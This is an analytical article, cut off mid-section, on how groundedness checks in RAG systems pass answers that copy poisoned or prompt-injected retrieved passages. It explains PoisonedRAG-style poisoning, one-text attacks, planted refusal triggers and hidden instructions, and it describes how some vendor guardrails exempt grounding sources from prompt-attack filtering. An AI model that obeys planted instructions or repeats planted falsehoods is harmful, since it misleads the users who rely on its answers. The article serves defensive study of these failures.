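# When groundedness checks pass answers that repeat poisoned or injected retrieved text

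## Background: grounded answers, correct answers and planted text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. Search engines that write out an answer, company help desks and research assistants use it. The documents are meant to supply information missing from the model's training, including anything after its cutoff date, and to make the model less likely to make facts up. Many RAG systems end with a groundedness check, an automatic test of whether the retrieved documents support the answer. The check can pass the answer, block it or trigger a rewrite.

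A groundedness check compares the answer with the retrieved documents but doesn't test whether those documents are true. If someone has planted a false statement in them, an answer that repeats the statement is supported, while an answer that corrects it may not be.

### From question to checked answer

Suppose a parent asks a family-health assistant, "From what age can a baby eat honey?" The usual medical advice is to wait until twelve months, because honey can carry spores that cause infant botulism. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on RAG, divides this kind of system into three parts: a database of texts, a retriever and a language model.

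Software prepares the database before anyone asks a question. It cuts the documents into passages and, in most systems, turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. Passage length varies widely. Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026) used windows of 1,000 words with an overlap of 50 in *ORBITAI*, a test of a workplace assistant. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*.

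When the question arrives, the retriever embeds it too and scores every passage against it. Zou and colleagues write the score of a text T for a question Q as S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts and Sim is a similarity measure such as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The k passages with the highest scores become the retrieved context. Gupta and colleagues set k to two, and Wallat and colleagues set it to five. One of the databases in *PoisonedRAG* held 2,681,468 texts, so the model sees only a tiny part of the collection, chosen by resemblance to the question without regard to reliability. For the honey question, the retriever might return a children's hospital page with the sentence "Do not give honey to babies under twelve months."

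The passages then go into the model's prompt, usually with an instruction to answer from them alone. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) gave a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, three true but off-topic passages per question, and the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. When it had no passages and was allowed to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. Fasolino concludes that retrieved context replaces model memory (what a model knows from training) instead of competing with it. One compressed model and 37 distinct questions are thin evidence for a general rule, but the result shows that a model can follow the instruction even when it could often answer correctly from memory.

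The groundedness check runs last and scores the answer against a grounding source, normally the same retrieved passages. A common technique is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The answer "From twelve months" passes because the hospital page entails it.

Suppose the top result is instead a page on which a honey seller has written that honey is safe from six months. Every step runs as before. The retriever finds a page that closely matches the question, and the model repeats the age on it. The check finds that age in the grounding source, so the wrong answer passes and reaches the parent.

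### Support and truth

Faithfulness, or groundedness, is the degree to which the retrieved context supports the answer's claims. Correctness is whether the answer is true, whatever the context contains. Researchers working on automatic summarisation made this distinction before RAG systems were common.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, gave trained annotators 500 BBC news articles, each with four one-sentence summaries from different models and one by the journalist. The team counted any part of a summary that the article did not support as a hallucination. Depending on the model, 73% to 79% of summaries contained at least one. So did 77% of the journalists' summaries, since reporters know things that they leave out of their articles. An unsupported statement can therefore still be true, and the team called such statements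 factual hallucinations. One model dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but not in the article. The models rarely produced hallucinations of this kind. The best model's summaries were faithful 26.9% of the time and unfaithful but true a further 7.8%.

Maynez and colleagues judged the truth only of summaries that had not already been marked faithful, so they did not look for summaries that were faithful to a false article. They also told annotators to count a summary as not factual if it contradicted its article. Both choices were reasonable for BBC news, but the second rule would mark the right answer as false if the source were the honey seller's page. Their automatic entailment score, a forerunner of today's NLI checks, correlated better with the faithfulness ratings (0.43) than with the truth ratings (0.26). They warned that the score is easy to game because a document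 always entails its own first sentence. A falsehood copied from the source scores well for the same reason.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest definition of support. In its framework, "attributable to identified sources", a statement s made at time t is attributable to a set of passages P if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s." One example passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music*. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes because a reader can work out his age from the two dates. The test is otherwise strict. If a page gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, the answer "late 1904" fails.

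The judgment does not depend on whether P is right. The instructions tell raters to ignore whether the source document is correct or trustworthy, and leave that to a separate task. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging factuality, and describe checking a text against a known source as "necessary but not sufficient" for its quality. That holds when the source is sound. When the source is poisoned, support is no longer even necessary, because the planted page does not support the answer a parent needs.

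In practice, it is easy to treat grounded answers as correct ones. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, a guide to testing applications built on language models, suggests that a team could test whether a chatbot with a knowledge base is "accurate" by checking that the retrieved documents support every factual claim and that dates and numbers match the source. This is sensible engineering, but it checks answers against the knowledge base rather than the world, so it tests accuracy only to the extent that the knowledge base is correct.

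The word "faithful" has a second sense in this literature. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the claim and also helped cause the model to make it. They call support alone citation correctness. To show that the two can differ, they took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model trained for RAG, and appended them to other documents. For example, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model then cited that passage for who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited a random doctored document 12% of the time, and 57% of the time when the doctored document was one it had judged relevant but had not cited before.

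Here "faithful" means that the cited page supports the answer, whether or not it caused the answer. The stricter sense, which requires the model to have relied on the page, wouldn't protect the parent either. A model that answers "six months" because the planted page gives six months has relied on that page, so its citation is faithful in both senses. Wallat and colleagues note in passing that an answer can be wrong despite proper citations if the cited document contains false information.

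### Four combinations

An answer can be supported or unsupported, and true or false, which gives four cases. The last column shows the verdict of a check that works exactly as defined.

| Case | Retrieved text | Model's answer | Groundedness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded and true | Hospital page: no honey before twelve months | "From twelve months" | Passes |
| Grounded and false | Planted page: honey is safe from six months | "From six months" | Passes |
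| Ungrounded and true | Planted page: honey is safe from six months | "From twelve months", from model memory | Fails |
| Ungrounded and false | Hospital page: no honey before twelve months | "From nine months" | Fails |

Groundedness checks are meant to catch answers like "from nine months", where the model departs from accurate documents. As long as the documents are true, an answer that contradicts them fails the check and is also wrong. With planted text, the check passes the wrong answer, "six months", and rejects the correct one, "twelve months".

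A true answer can also lack support without any attack, for instance when the retrieved page covers the nutritional value of honey but doesn't mention age. Commey lists "Correct but Unsupported" among the ways a RAG system can fail. Such an answer is a failure for an insurer or a law firm that wants every statement traceable to a file, but it is still the best answer available to the parent.

Fasolino found the grounded-and-false case by accident. An earlier version of the study counted an answer as poorly supported when fewer than 30% of its words occurred in the retrieved passages. But a rule had corrupted those passages, for example by changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Madrid, so an answer that copied the corruption counted as well supported. Fasolino withdrew the measure. Any measure that checks answers against the corrupted text has this fault, however refined it is.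 Word overlap is also much cruder than a modern check. The answer "located in Madrid, Spain, not France" shared two thirds of its words even with the true passage.

Real answers don't always fit one row. Retrieved context often contains both the hospital page and the planted page, so "six months" and "twelve months" each have one passage supporting them and one contradicting them. The "according to P" test has no obvious verdict when P contradicts itself, so the result depends on how the check handles conflict. An answer can also mention the planted claim without endorsing it, as in "One site gives six months, but that is unsafe." A refusal makes no claim about honey, and Gupta and colleagues note that a response that rightly admits the evidence is missing can be faithful and still score as incorrect, because the question had an answer.

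### Who plants the text

RAG poisoning means adding or altering documents so that the system gives an answer the attacker chose. Zou and colleagues formalised a version in which the attacker picks a target question ("Who is the CEO of OpenAI?") and a target answer ("Tim Cook"), then writes a few texts that each meet two conditions. The retrieval condition requires the text to score high enough against the question to be among the top k results. The generation condition requires the model to give the target answer when that text is its only context. A text can meet the first condition but fail the second, as a copy of the question would, because it matches perfectly but contains no answer. The attack therefore joins two pieces of text, one written for the retriever and one for the model.

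The conditions do not require an answer to pass a groundedness check, but an answer that repeats a false claim will usually pass anyway. A passage that leads a model to answer "Tim Cook" when it is the only context provided will usually present Tim Cook as the CEO, which is all the support the check requires. In *RAGuard*, a proposed defence, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) created false passages by adding fabricated statements to a genuine passage, flipping a key fact in it, or inserting a misleading step of reasoning.

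Indirect prompt injection plants an instruction, whereas poisoning plants a claim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for instructions hidden in content that a model will process. The model then follows them as if the user had given them. The paper argues that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions because both reach the model as text in one prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues found that text on a web page, hidden from human visitors, could steer the Bing chatbot in the browser's sidebar. The US standards agency NIST (2025) stresses that a third party mounts the attack and that the user is often the one harmed.

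The terms "poisoning" and "prompt injection" overlap in the literature. NIST classes knowledge-base poisoning, with *PoisonedRAG* as its example, as indirect prompt injection. Kumar and colleagues treat instruction injection as a separate class outside their defence, and Zou and colleagues regard it as a rival method that is easier to detect. For groundedness, it is more useful to distinguish planted claims from planted instructions. A planted claim supports an answer that repeats it, whereas an order to reply "six months" to any question about honey asserts nothing about honey. A careful reader would therefore object to the statement "according to this page, babies can eat honey from six months". Experiments are needed to show whether an automatic check would reject it too. An attacker can avoid that uncertainty by planting the claim next to the instruction. If the instruction makes the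 model tell the user to do something, such as visit a link, the output is a command, which the framework of Rashkin and colleagues does not cover.

Both attacks share a threat model, meaning a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacker can write to something the retriever searches, but cannot change the model, the user's question or the check. Kumar and colleagues describe nearly the same limits, with write access to the corpus but no access to model weights, queries or prompts. Write access can be easy to get. Zou and colleagues point to Wikipedia, fake news, purpose-built websites and insiders with access to a company's files. For Wikipedia, an earlier study conservatively estimated that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of documents. Greshake and colleagues add search-engine optimisation, which pushes a page up the results, and emails sent to an assistant that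 processes the inbox. The attacker may also know which retriever the system uses, since many are public. In Fasolino's experiments the tampering happens after retrieval, as with a compromised cache, which requires a different kind of access. Those results are evidence about what a model does with false text it has been given, but not about whether planted text would be retrieved.

The attacker cannot change the check's code or settings but can write to the corpus. The check uses whatever the retriever returned as its grounding source, so if the retriever returns planted text, the check judges the answer partly against text the attacker wrote.

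Sources can also be wrong without anyone intending it. A hospital clerk could mistype twelve months as two, or the collection could include a childcare manual from before doctors linked honey with botulism. A groundedness check passes an answer that repeats the typing error, the old manual or the honey seller's page, because in each case the answer matches the text. The time t in Rashkin and colleagues' definition does not help with the manual, because it fixes the meaning of phrases like "15 years ago" in the answer and does not test whether the source is still current. An honest mistake is not aimed at a particular question, and other pages will often contradict it. An attacker, however, chooses the question, writes the passage to match it, and can plant enough copies to fill the retrieved context, leaving no room for pages that contradict it.

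## What definitions and product manuals say the check tests

Groundedness checks use a language model or a smaller classifier, in place of a careful reader, to judge whether an answer holds "according to P", then turn those judgments into a score. The manuals for these checks differ on what counts toward the score, and the differences matter when the context contains a planted passage.

### Counting supported claims

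Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a page from the manual of an open-source library for evaluating RAG systems, sets out the usual calculation. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and decides, for each one, whether it follows from the retrieved context. The score is then

faithfulness = (claims that the context supports) / (all claims in the answer)

In the manual's example, the context gives Albert Einstein's date of birth as 14 March 1879 and describes him as German-born. The answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879" makes two claims. The context supports the country but not the date, so the answer scores 0.5. With the date 14 March, it would score 1. If somebody had changed the date in the context to 20 March, the answer with the wrong date would score 1 and the one with the correct date would score 0.5. The OECD lists the same formula in its catalogue of metrics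 for trustworthy AI.

The model that judges the claims could in principle use knowledge from its training to reject an incorrect date or piece of feeding advice, but the usual design discourages this. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from a maker of monitoring software for AI applications, warns that judges tend to mark true statements as supported whether or not the context contains them. Its sample prompt therefore says that outside knowledge doesn't count, "even if the claim is true". This instruction stops the judge from passing a true claim that is missing from the context, but it also leaves the judge no grounds for rejecting "six months" when a passage states it.

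Such instructions may not completely stop the judge from using knowledge from outside the context. In another Ragas example, the context describes the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" of 15 January 1967 and never uses the words "Super Bowl". An answer giving that date for the first Super Bowl still scores 1.0, which makes sense only if the judge uses outside knowledge that both names refer to the same game. A judge that uses such knowledge to accept a claim might also use it to reject one, so we can't tell from the definition alone how often a real check passes planted text.

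### Support, or merely no contradiction

DeepEval, another open-source evaluation tool, uses the same fraction but counts claims differently. According to DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, a claim is "truthful" if it doesn't contradict any facts in the retrieved context. A claim about something the context never mentions therefore counts as truthful.

The blogger eyanpen, in *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, explains the mechanics. The judge labels each claim "yes" (it agrees with the context), "no" (it contradicts the context) or "idk" (the context doesn't settle it). Only "no" costs anything:

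score = (all claims − "no" claims) / all claims

eyanpen had asked a RAG system how a 5G network sets up a data session. The retriever found only entries from tables of contents, and the system wrote a detailed technical answer anyway. The judge labelled all 20 claims "idk", so the answer scored (20 − 0)/20 = 1.00. A setting called penalize_ambiguous_claims subtracts the "idk" claims as well and would have brought the score down to 0. DeepEval leaves it off by default.

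DeepEval's descriptions of its faithfulness metric are inconsistent. According to the FAQ on the same page, a true claim missing from the retrieved text still counts as unfaithful, which is the Ragas rule. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, also describes the metric on its hosted platform as counting supported claims. A newer mode uses a separate model, Jev, for scoring and combines three ratings: whether the context supports every claim (with double weight), whether no claim contradicts it, and how much of the answer is grounded. Two teams reporting the same DeepEval faithfulness score could therefore be measuring different things.

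A biomedical experiment shows how much the two rules can differ. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) compared five ways of retrieving passages for 250 questions based on research abstracts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also judged them for DeepEval. Its baseline answers, written without any passages, had the highest mean faithfulness, 0.978, while the five retrieval methods scored between 0.893 and 0.902.

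Bal and Puhan call the 0.978 score a measurement artefact, since an empty context contains nothing to contradict. The no-context answers scored only 0.287 on a separate measure of how well they addressed the question, while answers with retrieval scored at least 0.658. Refusals may explain part of both no-context scores. The prompt told the model to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the documents didn't contain enough evidence, and that reply makes hardly any claims and doesn't answer the question.

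Bal and Puhan first define faithfulness as support for every claim, but then explain the 0.978 score by the absence of contradiction. They also take the steady scores of about 0.9 with retrieval as a sign that their prompt suppressed hallucination. That is hard to accept because answers generated without retrieved documents scored higher.

This experiment included no planted text, but the two rules can score an answer differently when it follows a planted instruction. If the honey seller's page contains only an order to reply "six months" and no other passage mentions an age, the Ragas formula scores that answer 0 because nothing supports it, provided the judge doesn't mistake the order for evidence. DeepEval's default scores it 1 because nothing contradicts it. If the planted text is a claim that no other passage disputes, both rules give the same score to an answer that repeats it.

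### One planted passage among five

The retriever will often return the planted page alongside clean ones. AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases* gives five passages as the default maximum, so one poisoned passage and four clean ones is a realistic mix.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that scores an answer against a set of reference texts, which Google calls "facts". Every claim must follow entirely from one or more of these facts. The service treats each sentence as one claim, so "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", about the film *Titanic*, gets no citation even though Winslet was in it. IBM's Granite Guardian is a family of open models that screen the inputs and outputs of other models. Its groundedness test flags an answer containing claims "not supported by or contradicted by the provided context". Read literally, this means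 the context must support a claim and not contradict it.

The table applies the three rules to an answer whose only claim is the age at which a baby can eat honey. The fifth passage is always the honey seller's page, which gives the age as six months.

| The four clean passages | Answer | Some passage supports it (Google Cloud) | No passage contradicts it (DeepEval's default) | Both conditions (IBM) |
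|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give twelve months | "Six months" (false) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Give twelve months | "Twelve months" (true) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Don't mention an age | "Six months" (false) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Don't mention an age | "Twelve months" (true) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

When the clean passages give the right age, none of the rules separates the true answer from the false one. The support rule passes "six months" if even one planted passage supports it. The other two rules reject "six months", but they also reject "twelve months", so an attacker who fails to mislead the parent can still block the correct answer. When the clean passages cover something else, such as the sugar content of honey, or when the attacker plants all five passages, all three rules pass the false answer and reject the true one.

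The contradiction rule gives less protection when answers are longer. Suppose an answer makes nine harmless claims about weaning and one false claim about the age at which a baby can eat honey, and the clean passages contradict only the false one. The answer scores 0.9, far above DeepEval's default pass mark of 0.5, so it passes and the parent gets the wrong age.

Real checks may not match the table. A judge usually receives all the passages at once, and if four contradict one, its verdict might follow the majority or the first passage. AWS says its check combines several grounding sources and evaluates them together, but gives no rule for sources that disagree. Some proposed defences check each source separately for this reason.

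*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM's researchers trained their check. They started from two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and SQuAD. They used the original correct answers as grounded examples and had a language model write incorrect ones as ungrounded examples. They also added two standard NLI datasets. In the question-answering examples, the grounded answer is always correct, so these examples don't teach the model how to treat a false answer that the context supports.

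Padhi and colleagues then tested the check on TRUE, a benchmark of texts that people labelled for consistency with a source. The larger version averaged an AUC of 0.854. AUC is the chance that a check scores a randomly chosen grounded text above a randomly chosen ungrounded one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rival model, MiniCheck, averaged 0.873. The IBM model's lowest score was 0.719, on news summaries that Maynez and colleagues collected. All these figures measure how well a check judges whether a source supports a text. A check that scores higher will follow its grounding source more reliably, including when the source is planted.

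### Correcting an answer towards its source

Most checks score an answer or block it, but Microsoft's can also rewrite it. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a service in Azure, its cloud platform, that takes an answer and a list of grounding sources. A fast mode labels the answer grounded or ungrounded, and a slower one explains which parts lack support. An optional correction feature, still in preview, replaces the ungrounded parts with text that matches the sources.

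Microsoft gives four examples. In one, the answer reads "The patient name is Kevin", the source reads "The patient name is Jane", and the service returns Jane. In another, the service changes an answer's date for the Battle of Hastings from 1065 to 1066 to match the source. In each example the source happens to be right. In the patient example, nothing else in the request identifies the patient, so the service can only rely on the source.

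In a reversed version of the Hastings example, the source reads "The Battle of Hastings occurred in 1065", and the model gives the true date, 1066, from memory. If the service behaves as Microsoft documents, it will flag 1066 as ungrounded and return "The Battle of Hastings occurred in 1065." This is an inference from the documented behaviour, not a test result. The correcting model might recognise such a famous date and leave it alone, but it would be much less likely to recognise a false interest rate or product version, two of Microsoft's other examples.

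Correction makes a planted page more harmful. A check that only blocks "twelve months" leaves the parent without an answer, and they may then go to a doctor or another website, but a check that corrects it to "six months" replaces the model's true answer with a false one. Microsoft offers a medical setting for the service and suggests using it to verify "the accuracy of medical answers and advice", which would include the answer to the honey question.

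### What Amazon's other filters skip

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building applications on language models, includes a set of filters called Guardrails. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes the filter that deals with retrieved text. This filter gives each answer a grounding score and a relevance score, which measures whether the answer addresses the question. The developer sets a threshold from 0 to 0.99 for each score, and the filter can block answers that score lower.

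AWS illustrates the two scores with a source reading "London is the capital of UK. Tokyo is the capital of Japan" and a question about Japan's capital. The answer "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant but ungrounded, while "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant. If an attacker planted the sentence "The capital of Japan is London" in the source, an answer that repeated it would be grounded and relevant. The relevance score adds no protection because the attacker wrote the sentence to answer that question.

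AWS says that a higher threshold blocks more ungrounded content. But a near-verbatim copy of a planted sentence should score close to the maximum and pass almost any threshold, while a true answer from model memory should score low and be among the first blocked. The default version of the check, which AWS calls the Classic tier, marks down anything that the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences. An answer such as "One site gives six months, but that is unsafe" would then lose points for its warning. These are again readings of the manual, but they suggest that an operator who tightens the check after a poisoning scare could make matters worse.

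Bedrock also has filters for banned words and topics, harmful content, personal data and prompt attacks, which are attempts to override the developer's instructions. By default, these filters skip any text the developer tagged as a grounding source. So if a planted passage contains an order to the model, the tag that makes the passage a reference for the grounding check also exempts it from prompt attack detection.

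Bedrock's filters other than the groundedness check ignore text marked only "grounding_source", but the developer can send the text through those filters while still using it as the reference. In the Converse and ApplyGuardrail programming interfaces, the developer gives the text the qualifiers ["grounding_source", "guard_content"]. In the Invoke interface, the developer nests the grounding-source tag inside a guardContent tag.

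Many developers never tag passages by hand, because Bedrock can search a knowledge base and write the answer in one operation. AWS warns in *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data* that guardrails cover only the user's input and the generated response, and are "not applied to the references retrieved from Knowledge Bases at runtime". A developer who wants the passages screened could fetch them separately and submit them with both qualifiers before the model sees them.

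This kind of screening targets planted instructions and would do little against planted claims. Even a perfect prompt attack filter would pass "Honey is safe from six months", because the sentence contains no order, insult or personal data and looks like any other sentence about feeding babies.

### Fifty answers from a poisoned context

A hypothetical example shows how a check can change which answers users see. Suppose a system given poisoned context writes 50 answers, of which 30 repeat the falsehood and 20 give the truth from the model's memory. No clean passage supports the true answer. Suppose also that the check passes 95% of the false answers, because the planted text supports them, but only 20% of the true ones.

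| | Before the check | Passed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 30 | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| True answers | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 50 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Share that is false | 60% | about 88% | about 9% |

On average, the check cuts false answers only from 30 to 28.5, but it removes four fifths of the true ones. A user who treats a pass as a sign of quality would be better off with no check, since a passed answer is more likely to be false than an unchecked one.

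A check that passes false answers at a higher rate than true ones raises the share of false answers, whatever the starting mix. Suppose there are 30 false answers and 20 true ones before the check, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing the check's pass rate for false answers by its pass rate for true ones gives 95/20 = 4.75, and multiplying the starting odds by that ratio gives about 7.1 to 1 among the answers that pass. These pass rates are made up, and real ones can only come from tests on poisoned documents.

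The result assumes that no clean passage supports the truth. If one did, a check that followed the support rule might pass 95% of the true answers too. Then 28.5 false answers and 19 true ones would get through, and the check would leave the false share at 60%.

Correcting rejected answers changes the results more than blocking them does. If the service rewrote all 16 rejected true answers to match the planted text, and the 1.5 rejected false answers stayed false, users would receive 46 false answers out of 50, compared with 30 if the check were off.

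An operator could easily miss all this. Langfuse suggests scoring a sample of 5% to 10% of live traffic and raising an alert when the average falls. Fifty poisoned answers among 10,000 would hardly move the average, and most of them would score well. Langfuse's recommendation to have a person review low-scoring answers is more promising. In the example, nearly all the rejected answers are true, and a reviewer who compared "twelve months" with a passage giving six might well notice that the passage was wrong.

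### Who vouches for the sources

Some practitioners complain that a passing score misleads users. eyanpen calls the 1.00 for an answer with no supporting text "clearly misleading", and Bal and Puhan warn that reporting faithfulness alone can misrepresent a system's quality. Their examples involve missing context, but the complaint applies more strongly to planted context, where a wrong answer gets a high score.

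Vendors' terms can make a groundedness check sound like a test of truth. Google Cloud describes its support score as showing "the overall accuracy of the response" and calls whatever text the developer supplies "facts". DeepEval labels claims "truthful" and calls statements extracted from the context "truths". AWS is more careful and defines grounding as being "factually accurate based on the source", although a hurried reader may remember only "factually accurate". A parent who sees a "verified" badge on an answer won't know what these terms mean without having read the formula behind the score.

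Defenders of the check reply that it is meant only to measure fidelity to documents. Langfuse describes faithfulness as a test against "documents you control rather than against world knowledge". DataRobot, which sells a platform for building and running AI systems, documents a benchmark that "intentionally" scores a true answer as a hallucination if the supplied passage doesn't contain it. The operator is then responsible for the documents. Microsoft likewise advises operators to keep grounding sources accurate and up to date, to take product names and version numbers from official documentation, and to compare historical material with trusted academic databases.

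It makes sense to check answers against the documents rather than the model's memory, because the documents are often newer. In one of Microsoft's examples, the source gives an interest rate of 4.5% and the model answers 5%. A check that relied on memory might accept the old rate, and it would be useless for a product version released last week. But a check against the documents can't tell whether the bank or an attacker changed the rate, so a person or another system has to determine which documents to trust.

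The reply is convincing for a bank that answers from its own published rates, where only a few people can write to the collection and someone is responsible for each page. It is much weaker for an assistant that searches the web, a public wiki or an inbox. The operator doesn't control these sources, and Zou and colleagues and Greshake and colleagues expect attackers to plant text in them. Following Microsoft's advice there would mean checking each retrieved page against a trusted reference before answering, and an operator who had such a reference for every question could answer from it directly. DeepEval has a separate hallucination metric that compares answers with context the developer already knows to be correct. That works for a prepared set of test questions, but not for new questions from a parent, because no one has prepared correct passages for them.

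## Experiments on how often models repeat or obey planted text

A groundedness check can pass a planted falsehood only if the model repeats it. In experiments, models do this anywhere from almost never to almost always. The rate depends mostly on how much correct text the model receives alongside the planted text, which model is used, and whether the attacker wants the model to state something false or do something harmful.

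### Five planted passages out of five

Most research on RAG poisoning builds on the *PoisonedRAG* experiments. Zou and colleagues built RAG systems on three public question-answering datasets: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which use text from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO, which has 8.8 million texts from web pages. They picked 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. With no attack, their default system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly, depending on the dataset. They then planted five passages per question, each a few dozen words long and written to support the wrong answer.

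The system, running on Google's PaLM 2, now gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the Natural Questions targets, 99% of the HotpotQA ones and 91% of the MS-MARCO ones. Seven other models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, had similar attack success rates, between 86% and 98%, whether software or the researchers judged the answers. The attacker in these runs couldn't read the database or query the retriever or the model. Giving the attacker full knowledge of the retriever made little difference for most models.

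The attack almost always succeeded partly because the system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted. The model therefore rarely received any clean text, and neither would a groundedness check using the same passages. Without clean text, a wrong answer passes under all the rules in the product manuals.

Zou and colleagues also tried cruder attacks, which show what each part of the planted text contributes. When they planted only copies of the question, the retriever returned them every time, but the attack succeeded on just 3% of the Natural Questions targets because the copies contained no answer. Without the part written for the retriever, the false passages made up only about half of the retrieved passages, yet the attack still succeeded 69% of the time. Planted instructions to give the wrong answer succeeded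 62% of the time on Natural Questions and 93% on HotpotQA.

These rates slightly overstate how often the models were deceived. The software counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained the attacker's wording, so it would also count answers that mentioned the falsehood only to reject it. This flaw matters more in trials of defences. When the researchers read the answers themselves, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. The largest drop for any model was eight percentage points.

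Later researchers developed attacks that need less planted text or have a different aim. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which limits the attacker to one planted text per question. A single text takes less work to write and is easier to hide, but it has to override whatever clean passages the retriever returns. Other researchers planted text that makes the system refuse to answer either chosen questions or any question containing a trigger word, such as a company's name.

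### When the collection holds more correct text

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the same tests on 13 of these attacks and seven defences. They used the three datasets from *PoisonedRAG* and two more, SQuAD and BoolQ. They also made a medium and a large expansion of each dataset by adding texts that contain the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini answered each question from five retrieved passages and judged whether the answer was correct or the attacker's. Each type of attack had 100 target questions, none of which got the attacker's answer without an attack.

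The table gives the share of questions on which the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Dataset | Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| | CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| | CorruptRAG-AK | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| | CorruptRAG-AK | 96% | 66% | 44% |
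| BoolQ | PoisonedRAG | 65% | 35% | 11% |
| | CorruptRAG-AK | 91% | 48% | 18% |
| SQuAD | PoisonedRAG | 91% | 21% | 4% |
| | CorruptRAG-AK | 96% | 65% | 33% |

Even on the original Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time, compared with the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Retrieval can't explain the difference, because planted passages again made up 96% of those retrieved. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is the change of language model, which was needed because Google had withdrawn PaLM 2. Judging answers by meaning instead of matching words may also have lowered the figure a little.

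GPT-4o-mini still answered 27 of the 100 poisoned questions correctly. If 96% of the 500 retrieved passages were planted, only about 20 were clean, so at most about 20 questions had a clean passage. At least seven of the correct answers therefore probably came from the model's memory, and a groundedness check that follows its definition would reject them.

Adding correct texts weakens the attack mainly by pushing planted passages out of the top five. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's share of the top five places fell from 96% to 48% in the medium expansion and 19% in the large one. But the content of the other passages also seems to matter. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, false passages that took about half the places still succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 11% in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough. Still,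 Zhang and colleagues found that most questions in the original dataset bring up only one correct text, so a planted passage there competes mostly with passages that don't answer the question, while in the expanded versions it competes with several that do.

The finding is reassuring for a question about babies and honey, which hundreds of health pages answer correctly. It is less reassuring for questions about the opening hours of a small clinic or the latest version of a little-used program, where perhaps one page has the right answer. An attacker can choose to target questions like these.

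CorruptRAG-AK, one of two variants of the one-text attack, held up much better than the other attacks. In the medium expansion of Natural Questions, its passages made up a slightly smaller share of the retrieved passages than PoisonedRAG's (40% against 48%), but it succeeded more than four times as often. The wording of a planted passage can therefore matter as much as the number of passages. But these rates don't show what a single planted text can do, because the attack's retrieval score on HotpotQA was 1.0, which is possible with five retrieved passages only if the team planted five texts.

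In the medium expansion of Natural Questions, the system correctly answered 65% of the questions PoisonedRAG targeted, often with planted passages in the context. A groundedness check that requires every passage to agree with the answer could reject many of these correct answers, even though the attack failed.

Attacks meant to make the model refuse followed the same pattern. The simplest one, a planted instruction not to answer, worked on 85% of the original Natural Questions targets, 3% of those in the medium expansion, and 2% of those in the large one.

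None of the seven defences was a groundedness check. Filters that look for unnatural wording barely reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions, leaving it at 60%, which is unsurprising because planted passages are fluent prose. RobustRAG, which changes how the system combines passages, cut the rate to 31%. TrustRAG, which filters passages and also changes how the model uses the remaining ones, cut it to 5% and raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 68%.

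### Retrievers, models and second databases

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, studied which parts of a RAG system most affect poisoning. They varied the dataset, the retriever, the number of retrieved passages, the method of splitting documents, the number of databases and the language model, and tested all 432 combinations. The questions were 100 matched pairs from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. For each question, they generated one false encyclopaedia-style passage and added it to one or both databases.

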